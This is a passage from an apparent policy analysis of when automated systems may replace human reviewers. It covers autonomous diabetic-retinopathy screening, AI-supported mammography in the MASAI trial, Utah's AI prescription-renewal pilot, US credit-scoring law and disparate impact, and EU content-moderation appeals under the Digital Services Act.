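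Testing on stored images would have made the software look more accurate. An almost identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts graded the same images that the software analyzed. In the clinics, less experienced people took the software's images, and the experts graded better ones. A developer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 cases of disease, but in the clinics it missed about 13.

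The trial measured the system against a fixed target and included no doctors doing the same job. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye directly, detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases as judged by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so they support only a rough comparison. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should, so for many the alternative to the system is no examination.

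The system's two kinds of error have different consequences. Among the 819 people with usable results, it wrongly flagged 65, and a specialist would correct those mistakes after referral. It also missed 25 of the 198 people with disease. Nobody reviews a negative result, so those 25 would have to wait for the next screening or for symptoms. The system missed a smaller share of the most serious cases. It detected disease in 47 of the 51 people whose sight was in danger, including all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

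A specialist looking at the retina might also notice other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six have glaucoma. The software was not designed to detect glaucoma, so these cases don't count against its sensitivity. But missed glaucoma is a possible loss for patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist, though not for those who would have seen nobody.

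The maker has since reported that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The company also accepts liability by contract, which is unusual and gives it a reason to keep looking for errors after approval, although a patient still has to discover that a negative result was wrong before making a claim. Other makers have followed the same route. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a later system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, again comparing it with experts at a reading centre.

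### Replacing the second reader of a mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over most of the second reader's work. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

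*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. That difference could have been due to chance, and the false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29 percent, with 44 percent less reading work. Every mammogram still had a human reader. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, and a 44 percent cut leaves about 1,120, so only about one in eight mammograms had a second reader.

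Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more is not enough to show that the new arrangement is safe. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12 percent. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, and even the upper end was within the trial's non-inferiority margin.

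An 18 percent increase would mean about 320 more interval cancers for every million women screened. That is the unlikely end of the range, but a health service that adopts the system accepts some chance of it in return for nearly halving the radiologists' reading workload. The value of the additional detection is also uncertain. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The rest may be cancers that would have appeared after more than two years, or not at all. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

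MASAI's main strength is that it tested radiologists and the software working together. If the risk score made a radiologist careless with low-scoring mammograms, the missed cancers would appear in the results. The trial did not test the software alone, so a hospital can't use it to justify removing the remaining reader.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports how two versions of such software scored past Norwegian mammograms. The older one, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the software had cleared all the lower scores by itself, the programme would have missed the other 12.9 percent. With the newer version, it would have missed 6.5 percent. Neither version gave the top score to more than about 45 percent of interval cancers, which the two radiologists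 had missed. Some of the rest may not have been visible yet, but the figure fits the earlier point that machines and people tend to fail on the same hard cases.

### Autonomous image reading in Europe

EU law has no general exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess the maker's evidence before the product can carry a CE mark, which allows its sale throughout the EU. A program that lists treatment options for a doctor might therefore need this assessment in the EU but no advance review in the United States.

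The regulation does not forbid software from reading images alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. But an EU directive on radiation protection requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of the result, so a hospital with certified autonomous software may still need a doctor to answer for every X-ray. It is debatable whether a doctor can properly take responsibility for an image that nobody has looked at. The directive doesn't affect eye screening, because retinal photographs use ordinary light.

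Screening programmes add their own requirements. European guidelines recommend double reading of mammograms, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Germany requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A German clinic therefore can't drop the second reader just because the Swedish trial went well. Even if the software's maker has satisfied the device regulator, someone still has to persuade the programme to change its rule.

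### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a third approach, in which the state suspends its rules first and collects evidence while the system is in use. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI service has handled requests to renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines, including blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats. The AI may not start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled drugs.

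State officials and the company signed the legal waiver in October 2025. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing authority agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the service for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians for being named as the prescriber on renewals the AI handled, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. The agreement therefore allows a clinician to be named on a prescription without taking part in the decision. Injured patients keep their right to sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

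The human check shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

In every phase, the AI must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one. Nonalgorithmic says the 250 patients are counted separately for each group of medicines, but the signed agreement counts them across the whole pilot. That total is too small to reveal rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, it would have a 78 percent chance of completing the first phase without making one. With about 190 medicines on the list, doctors would see little more than one patient per medicine on average.

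The agreement also does not specify how often doctors must agree with the AI before it can move to the next phase. The company must report that rate and how often the AI approves requests, but officials decide whether Doctronic's results are good enough. IDx-DR's trial, by contrast, had a stated threshold for success.

Early results came from the company's own doctors. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations. The state has begun an independent review. The company has since reported 97 percent agreement and no adverse events. State records obtained by journalists and cited by Nonalgorithmic show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests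 between January and September. By the rule of three, even 600 renewals without a serious injury would be consistent with a serious injury rate as high as one in 200.

As with the bank clerk and the credit score, agreement with the AI doesn't alone show that the doctors read the cases, and nobody has reported how often two doctors would disagree about the same request. The seriousness of the doctors' disagreements with the AI is more informative. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that none carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

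In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if no one assessed them. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was concerned about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians objected similarly to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time, because a request for more medicine may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

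Doctronic's case depends on comparing its AI with a lower standard. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. If so, the check that the AI replaces may already be nominal in many clinics, and a machine that always asks about side effects could be an improvement. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy likewise considered whether the AI should have access to patients' medical records by looking at what information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

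The pilot is unlikely to settle this dispute, because the agreement does not provide for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way. The company must report only the harmful outcomes it becomes aware of. An AI renewal could replace a visit at which a doctor would have noticed a patient's kidney disease, and the company and the patient may both fail to connect the missed diagnosis to the renewal. Such harm could go uncounted even if doctors agreed with every renewal.

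Utah can waive only its own law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In the later phases, no clinician reviews each renewal before it takes effect, so the service would not fit the exemption for software that a clinician can check. It also has not had to pass a trial like IDx-DR's. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

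### Can a clinician's check replace proof?

The US exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for bad advice will reject it. How many errors reach patients depends on both how often the software is wrong and how often clinicians miss its errors. If a program is wrong in 5 percent of 10,000 recommendations and clinicians miss 30 percent of its errors, patients receive 150 wrong recommendations. If another program is wrong in only 1 percent and clinicians miss 80 percent of its errors, patients receive 80. The second program is safer in this example, even though clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. The exemption does not require the maker to measure the software's error rate or how often clinicians miss its errors.

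The assumption is most plausible when a clinician can look up the answer. If software warns that two drugs interact, a pharmacist can check the official label in a minute, as pharmacists checked reference books before the software existed. The exemption seems right for this kind of software, because requiring a clinical trial for every such warning would be expensive and might keep useful software off the market.

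An independent check is much less plausible for predictions. If a program puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 18 percent, the doctor can check the blood pressure and smoking history it used, but can't tell from these whether the right figure is 18 percent or 9. The patient's health over the next few years won't show it either, because one person either has a heart attack or doesn't. Only a study of many patients can show whether the program's percentages are accurate. The FDA recommends that makers describe such studies to clinicians, which helps, but the doctor is then relying on the maker's evidence instead of checking independently.

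Clinicians also can't review advice that the software never gives. The FDA recognises that automation bias causes clinicians to follow wrong advice and to make errors of omission, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. If a program fails to warn about a dangerous combination of drugs, the doctor has to notice the danger unaided, and may be less alert to it because the program usually gives a warning. The IDx-DR software had the same gap, but its trial measured it by counting the 25 cases the software missed.

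The fourth criterion covers much of what separates a real check from a nominal one. It requires information and excludes urgent decisions, and the FDA's examples involve a user with enough time and training. But the FDA is assuming this about the intended user. A maker can design a program for a doctor with half an hour to read the underlying studies, and a hospital can then give it to doctors with ten minutes per patient. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases", and leaves them to decide when.

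A maker could test whether clinicians catch the software's errors by planting some, including missing warnings, without running a trial as large as MASAI. If clinicians caught all of 60 planted errors, they would probably miss no more than 5 percent of errors of that kind. If they caught only half, the maker would have to show that the software itself is rarely wrong. To plant realistic errors, the maker would need to know something about how its software fails, which a device reviewer would also ask about first.

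## Statistical soundness and stated reasons: the standard in credit scoring

US credit law has never required lenders to have a person who can check an automated decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate. It covers every way of evaluating applicants, whether by a person or a scoring system, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2014), which took over most rulemaking under the act from the Federal Reserve in 2011. A lender can therefore replace its loan officers with software without first showing anyone that the software is as good as they were.

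### From a loan officer to a cutoff

A lender builds a score from the records of past borrowers. It looks for facts that distinguish those who repaid from those who didn't, such as missed payments or heavy debts, and gives each fact a number of points. When someone applies, software adds up the points and approves the application if the total reaches a cutoff. One decision about where to set the cutoff replaces many separate judgements by loan officers.

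In an invented example, a lender earns $200 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $1,800 if the borrower defaults. If d is the chance of default, lending is worthwhile when

(1 − d) × 200 > d × 1,800,

which means that d must be below 10 percent. This is the earlier formula for the standard of proof, with the lender's own gains and losses as the only costs. An applicant who needs the loan to repair a car and keep a job may lose far more than $200 from a refusal, but the lender has no financial reason to count that.

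The Federal Reserve notes that loan officers and credit scoring both usually rely on credit agencies' records of past borrowing, and that many officers consider a score among other factors. A lender can therefore remove its officers gradually, by letting the score decide more of the cases.

### What "statistically sound" requires

Regulation B, which implements the act, does set a standard for some scores. It defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", in the text reproduced by Lexaris. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must meet four conditions:

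1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

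A lender that meets these conditions may use the applicant's age to predict repayment, as long as being 62 or older never counts against anyone. Age is otherwise a protected characteristic, like race, religion and sex, which a score may not use. The conditions matter only for this use of age. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that a lender may lawfully automate decisions with a system that doesn't meet them. The regulation then treats the system as "judgmental", the category that also covers loan officers, and restricts its use of age more tightly. The lender therefore bears no burden of proof for removing the loan officer from the decision, only for using age.

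The test is also fairly easy to pass. According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lenders must revalidate often enough to meet professional statistical standards, but the regulation sets no interval. A lender can check the share of late payers in each score band, or whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original data. It may start with a system built on other lenders' data, but must validate the system on its own data once it has some. None of this involves a comparison with loan officers, so a score that predicts repayment moderately well can pass even if the officers it replaces predicted it better.

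### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B also requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or say how to obtain them. Telling applicants that they fell short of the qualifying score is not enough.

With a simple score, the lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. In one method from the official commentary, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If the averages are 60 points for payment history, 40 for existing debts and 30 for length of credit history, and the applicant has 55, 15 and 10, the shortfalls are 5, 25 and 20. The main reasons are therefore heavy debts and a short credit history. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor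 may depend on dozens of others, so different methods of calculating the shortfalls can produce different reasons.

An applicant who is told that debts were the problem may notice that the file includes a loan they have already repaid. They can't tell from the stated reason whether the score gives debts too much weight, because that takes data on many borrowers. The regulation also doesn't entitle them to have a person reconsider the application. The duty to give reasons therefore helps people correct errors in their files, but does much less for those who are scored wrongly on accurate information.

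### A burden that changes hands

A score that ignores race can still refuse a much larger share of Black applicants than white ones, because the groups may differ in the factors it does use. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, also called the effects test, as a way to challenge such results. The Supreme Court had developed it in employment cases, beginning with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. It has three steps:

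1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, though neutral on its face, disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would meet the need as well.

A hypothetical lender uses a score that gives points for years at the current address, and it approves 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants. The applicants show that this factor causes much of the gap. The lender replies that dropping it would raise defaults from 5 to 6 percent. The applicants' expert then shows that using rent payments instead would keep defaults at 5 percent and raise the approval rate for Black applicants to 52 percent. The lender loses, even though it had a sound business reason and nobody intended to discriminate.

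The outcome of a close case depends on which burden the lender bears at the second step. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an employer had only to produce evidence of a business reason, while the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this for employment in 1991 by putting the burden of persuasion on the employer. The old commentary on Regulation B, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), cited the 1991 law for the burdens of proof.

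The test suits automated lending because it starts with results, which outsiders can sometimes measure, and then requires the lender to justify a model that only the lender can examine. The third step is harder for applicants because they need access to the model or its data to show that an alternative would work. Lenders can search for alternatives more easily because they can retrain a model many times and compare the results.

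### The rule of July 2026

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) calls this the most significant change to the regulation since its implementation. Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if someone intentionally designs or applies it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Because software has no intentions, applicants have to prove the intent of the people who built or used it. A developer who feeds in thousands of variables and never looks at the results by race may leave no evidence of intent.

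The legal dispute is over whether ECOA's wording covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing largely because the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on grounds such as race, a phrase that refers to an effect. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such language and only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. Opponents reply that this phrase covers effects too. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) gives the example of separating a banana from an orange by shape, which also separates them by colour. The example shows that unintended effects are possible, but not that Congress banned them.

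The opponents' better evidence is a Senate report from 1976, when Congress extended ECOA to race and other characteristics. The report said courts should look to the employment cases, "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof". The CFPB considers the report insufficient because the statute's text takes priority. It counts two federal appeals courts that have held that ECOA covers disparate impact and two that have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

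On policy, the CFPB feared that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing their rules, and to avoid new methods that might expand credit. Critics said that it gave no examples of lenders considering protected characteristics for this reason. They also argued that intent is hard to prove, especially with AI models. The CFPB accepted that some people may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it, but said it lacked the data to measure these effects. It also said that policy could not override the law. The agency moved the burden of proof because of how it read a statute, without finding that scores had become fairer.

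Lenders still face the test under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and some states apply a similar test to credit cards and car loans, as NCLC explains. The same score can therefore be open to challenge in some states but not others.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May to have the rule set aside. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Two of the plaintiffs are firms that help lenders test their models for discrimination. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they say they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. They have a financial interest in this claim, but if it is true, lenders are now producing less of the evidence that would show whether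 their scores discriminate.

### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors also care about scores because a bad model can lose a bank money. From 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It told banks to validate their models, monitor the results and have people independent of the developers challenge the models.

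The agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The new letter contains the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which still covers validation and monitoring but gives banks more room to adapt both to their own risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

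The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. It still applies to other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes, so it covers conventional machine-learning scores. A bank that used a chatbot to assess loan applications would have less official guidance for a newer and less tested method. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

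Even strict model guidance would leave two gaps. It is addressed to banks, but the CFPB estimates that Regulation B applies to about 12,000 deposit-taking institutions and 482,000 other lenders. It also protects the bank more than the applicant, because a score that approves too many bad borrowers can threaten the bank's survival, while refusing too many good ones only reduces its profits.

### When lenders replaced their underwriters

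The best direct comparison of people and software comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned applications to a human underwriter or an algorithm. Without random assignment, the lender might have given the software the easier applications. The working paper puts the sample at 140,000 applications. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than those underwritten by humans. If 10 percent of the human-underwritten loans had defaulted, the algorithm's rate would have been about 9.3 percent.

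People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones. This counts against the common plan of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to a person. But the gap was also larger at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Part of the gap may therefore come from bad incentives, which a lender could try to fix before replacing its staff.

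The results are strong evidence about profit but weaker evidence about borrowers' welfare. The algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates, so some of the additional profit may have come from borrowers paying more. Many loans were unfinished, so Jansen and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which of these would default. Given one loan that defaulted and one that didn't, the model would rank the defaulting loan as riskier 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a comment on the study, Indarte (2021) also asked whether its results would hold elsewhere.

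Automation can also change a whole market. When US mortgage lenders adopted automated underwriting in the 1990s, they also changed their lending rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, separated the effects of these two changes by comparing early systems with different characteristics. Freddie Mac's system, which introduced statistically informed rules, increased the share of loans that were large relative to income by around 30 percent, and places exposed to its first users had an early housing boom. A lender that compared its own software and underwriters loan by loan would have missed this effect on house prices.

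The evidence on discrimination favours software less clearly. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace studied US mortgages that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default, for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge one borrower more interest than another with the same fee. In a 2019 version, Black and Latino borrowers still paid 0.079 percentage points more than others with the same fee on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. Lenders that decided by algorithm discriminated about 40 percent less than those that dealt with borrowers face to face.

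The version published in 2022 found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for these guaranteed loans, and smaller gaps at the algorithmic lenders only for some federally insured loans. Removing the loan officer therefore doesn't reliably remove the disparity. Bartlett and his colleagues suggest that lenders charge more to borrowers who face less competition or are less likely to shop around. Software can do this without using race, and it would be difficult to prove that anyone intended the racial gap.

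Khoei cites a 2024 study by Sabrina Howell and colleagues as evidence that automation reduces discrimination. The study found that after traditional banks automated their processing of the US government's emergency business loans during the pandemic, they made more of these loans to Black-owned firms. The government bore the credit risk, so the result concerns removing human bias and delay from processing, not predicting who will repay.

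### The loans nobody made

All these comparisons are difficult to make for applicants who got no loan, since nobody learns whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender find out? |
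|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 665 | 35 | Yes |
| Refused for a short credit history | 100 | 96 | 4 | No |
| Refused for missed payments | 200 | 140 | 60 | No |

The people with short credit histories whom the lender refused would default only 4 percent of the time, so they are better risks than the people it approved, who default 5 percent of the time. The lender sees only the 5 percent rate and concludes that its score works well. With the earlier profit of $200 and loss of $1,800, refusing the people with short histories costs the lender $12,000 and denies credit to 96 people who would have repaid.

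Most members of the third group would repay too, but 30 percent would default, three times the lender's limit, and nothing in their files separates the good risks from the bad. Refusing them is reasonable, even though 140 of them would have repaid. By contrast, better data would correct the mistake with the second group.

Revalidation under Regulation B would not reveal that mistake, because a lender can calculate the share of late payers only in score bands where it has made loans, and it has made none below the cutoff. If the lender builds its next score from the same 700 borrowers, it may repeat the error with more confidence. It can satisfy its statisticians and supervisors every year while still refusing good borrowers.

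One remedy is to approve a random tenth of the people the score would refuse. On these figures, the lender would make 30 additional loans per 1,000 applicants, at an expected loss of $6,800. After 10,000 applicants, it would have lent to about 100 people with short credit histories, and about four of them would have defaulted. The 95 percent confidence interval for their default rate would run from 1.1 to 9.9 percent, just below the 10 percent limit. The experiment would cost $68,000, which the lender would recover from about 5,700 further applicants by lending to everyone in the short-history group. However, some of the other borrowers in the experiment would default and damage their credit records, so a lender might reasonably leave out the riskiest.

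Loan officers used to supply a little of this evidence by accident. Their standards varied, so a lenient officer would approve some people whom a strict colleague would have refused, and whether those people repaid showed which officer had been right. A single score with a fixed cutoff ends that variation. A lender that wants to learn about its wrongful refusals then has to pay for an experiment, and no rule described so far requires one.

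### A person on request in the EU

EU law gives refused borrowers another way to expose such mistakes. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Under Article 18, if the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention. The consumer can then

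- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing,
- express a point of view, and
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant if the assessment "involves" automated processing, and that they have a right to a human assessment. That wording makes these rights broader than those in Article 22 of the GDPR, which apply only to solely automated decisions. A lender can't avoid them by having a clerk approve each refusal, so applicants don't have to prove that the clerk's review was only nominal.

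The directive still lets software make the first decision, and doesn't require the lender to show that the software is as accurate as a loan officer. A person reviews the decision only if the applicant asks. Whether the appeal is a real check depends on the four conditions described earlier. A reviewer who can consider rent receipts, for example, might recognise a good borrower with a short credit history. If the lender tracks the loans it grants on review, it also learns something about its wrongful refusals, although people who appeal may not be typical of those it refused.

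Regulators were already acting under the GDPR. In 2025 Austria's data protection authority followed the SCHUFA judgment's approach in a case about a credit agency's automated score. The same year, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 over automated refusals of credit card applications. Several of the customers had good credit, and the company did not adequately explain its decisions when they asked. These possible mistakes came to light because the customers asked about them, and the company's repayment data could not have revealed them.

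## Disclosure and appeal: the standard in content moderation

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), as under the EU's consumer credit rules, software may decide first, and people become involved if someone complains. The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. A platform can remove a post or close an account automatically without first showing that its software is as good as a moderator. The platform must publish figures on the software's accuracy, give reasons for its decisions and handle complaints.

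### Why software may decide first

Moderators could not read everything even if the law required it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on Facebook and Instagram in three months. At one second per item, reviewing each 100 billion would take 28 million hours, or about 60,000 people working full time for the quarter. Reviewing only what the software wants to remove would take far less time, but a video of an attack can spread widely while it waits for a reviewer. A platform can also restore a wrongly removed post, so lawmakers have less reason to demand proof in advance than they do with aircraft.

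Moderating content can harm the people who do it, a problem mostly absent from the other three sectors. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, cites research describing the job as "trauma-inducing". In the earlier formula for the standard of proof, this harm adds to C2, the cost of keeping a human needlessly, and so lowers the threshold for removing one.

The usual argument for human moderators is that they understand context better than software does. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, notes that automated systems have removed drag performers' posts after misreading certain phrases, and that they can miss the number 88, which extremists use as code for "Heil Hitler". Human reviewers can also disagree about context. In 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the hanging of public officials, himself included, and a news outlet posted the speech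 on Facebook. According to Vargas Penagos, Meta's software flagged the video 45 times. One human reviewer found a violation, but another did not. Specialists then decided that the video could stay up, and the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review such decisions, agreed.

Some platforms test their software before they rely on it. Meta (2025) explains in a DSA report on Facebook for the first half of 2025 that a new system first runs without acting on anything, only recording what it would have done, and human reviewers judge the results. This test uses current posts and puts no user at risk, so a regulator could reasonably require it. The DSA sets no pass mark that a system must reach before it starts removing posts.

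### What platforms must disclose

Platforms must publicly report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. When they restrict a post, they must also send its author a statement of reasons that identifies the rule they applied and discloses any use of automation in finding the post or deciding what to do with it. Platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A platform can therefore change what counts as an error by rewriting its rules.

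The published error rates depend heavily on what the platform counts. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81 percent of them automatically. Meta reports that it later reversed 4.1 percent of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram together, which it calls the "automation overturn rate". But its separate rates for ordinary Facebook content are higher in all 24 official EU languages, from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 23.1 percent in Italian and 24.7 percent in Maltese. The lower overall rate may include the mass closure of fake accounts, whose owners have little reason to complain.

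A low overturn rate can also have more than one explanation. The rate for Irish was 6.3 percent, but Meta listed no reviewers for the language. Its software may make few mistakes in Irish, or Meta may have few people who can recognise them.

### A person for each complaint, or for the system

Users can contest almost any moderation decision free of charge, including a decision to leave up a post they reported. Under Article 20(6) of the DSA, a platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means. The wording is ambiguous about whether a person has to look at each complaint.

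Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the DSA does not require a person to review every complaint. Staff can supervise decisions without examining each one, and the DSA's preamble applies "subject to human review" to complaint systems, not to individual complaints. They also think that a duty to review every complaint would create a large, badly paid workforce that mostly approves the software's decisions. They would prefer a smaller group of experts to examine representative samples, find out what triggers mistakes and correct the system. As an exception, they think people who lose their accounts should generally be able to reach a human.

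The opposite reading relies on the words "not solely", which apply to the decisions themselves. If software rejects a complaint that no person has seen, it is hard to say what else the decision was based on. Data protection authorities have read "solely" in the GDPR as requiring more than token human involvement. Enarsson describes users as having to request human review of automated decisions, which assumes that a complaint leads to such a review. Vargas Penagos notes that the Council of Europe and a UN special rapporteur have called for human review to be available as a matter of human rights.

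Griffin and Stallman also say that reviewing every contested decision is impractical. That is plainly true of first decisions but less clearly true of complaints. The largest platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's tally of their own reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 1.5 million hours, or about 1,700 people working full time for the six months. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,400 people. Meta alone listed about 7,900 reviewers for EU languages in early 2025, although many of those working in Spanish and Portuguese also cover other continents.

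The largest platforms could therefore afford a short human review of every complaint. The stronger objection is that a hurried reviewer may achieve little and be a reviewer in name only. Reviewing only samples, as the moderation team did in the earlier example, leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. On these numbers, a platform could review samples and also give every complaint a short review.

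### Why reversals are not an error rate

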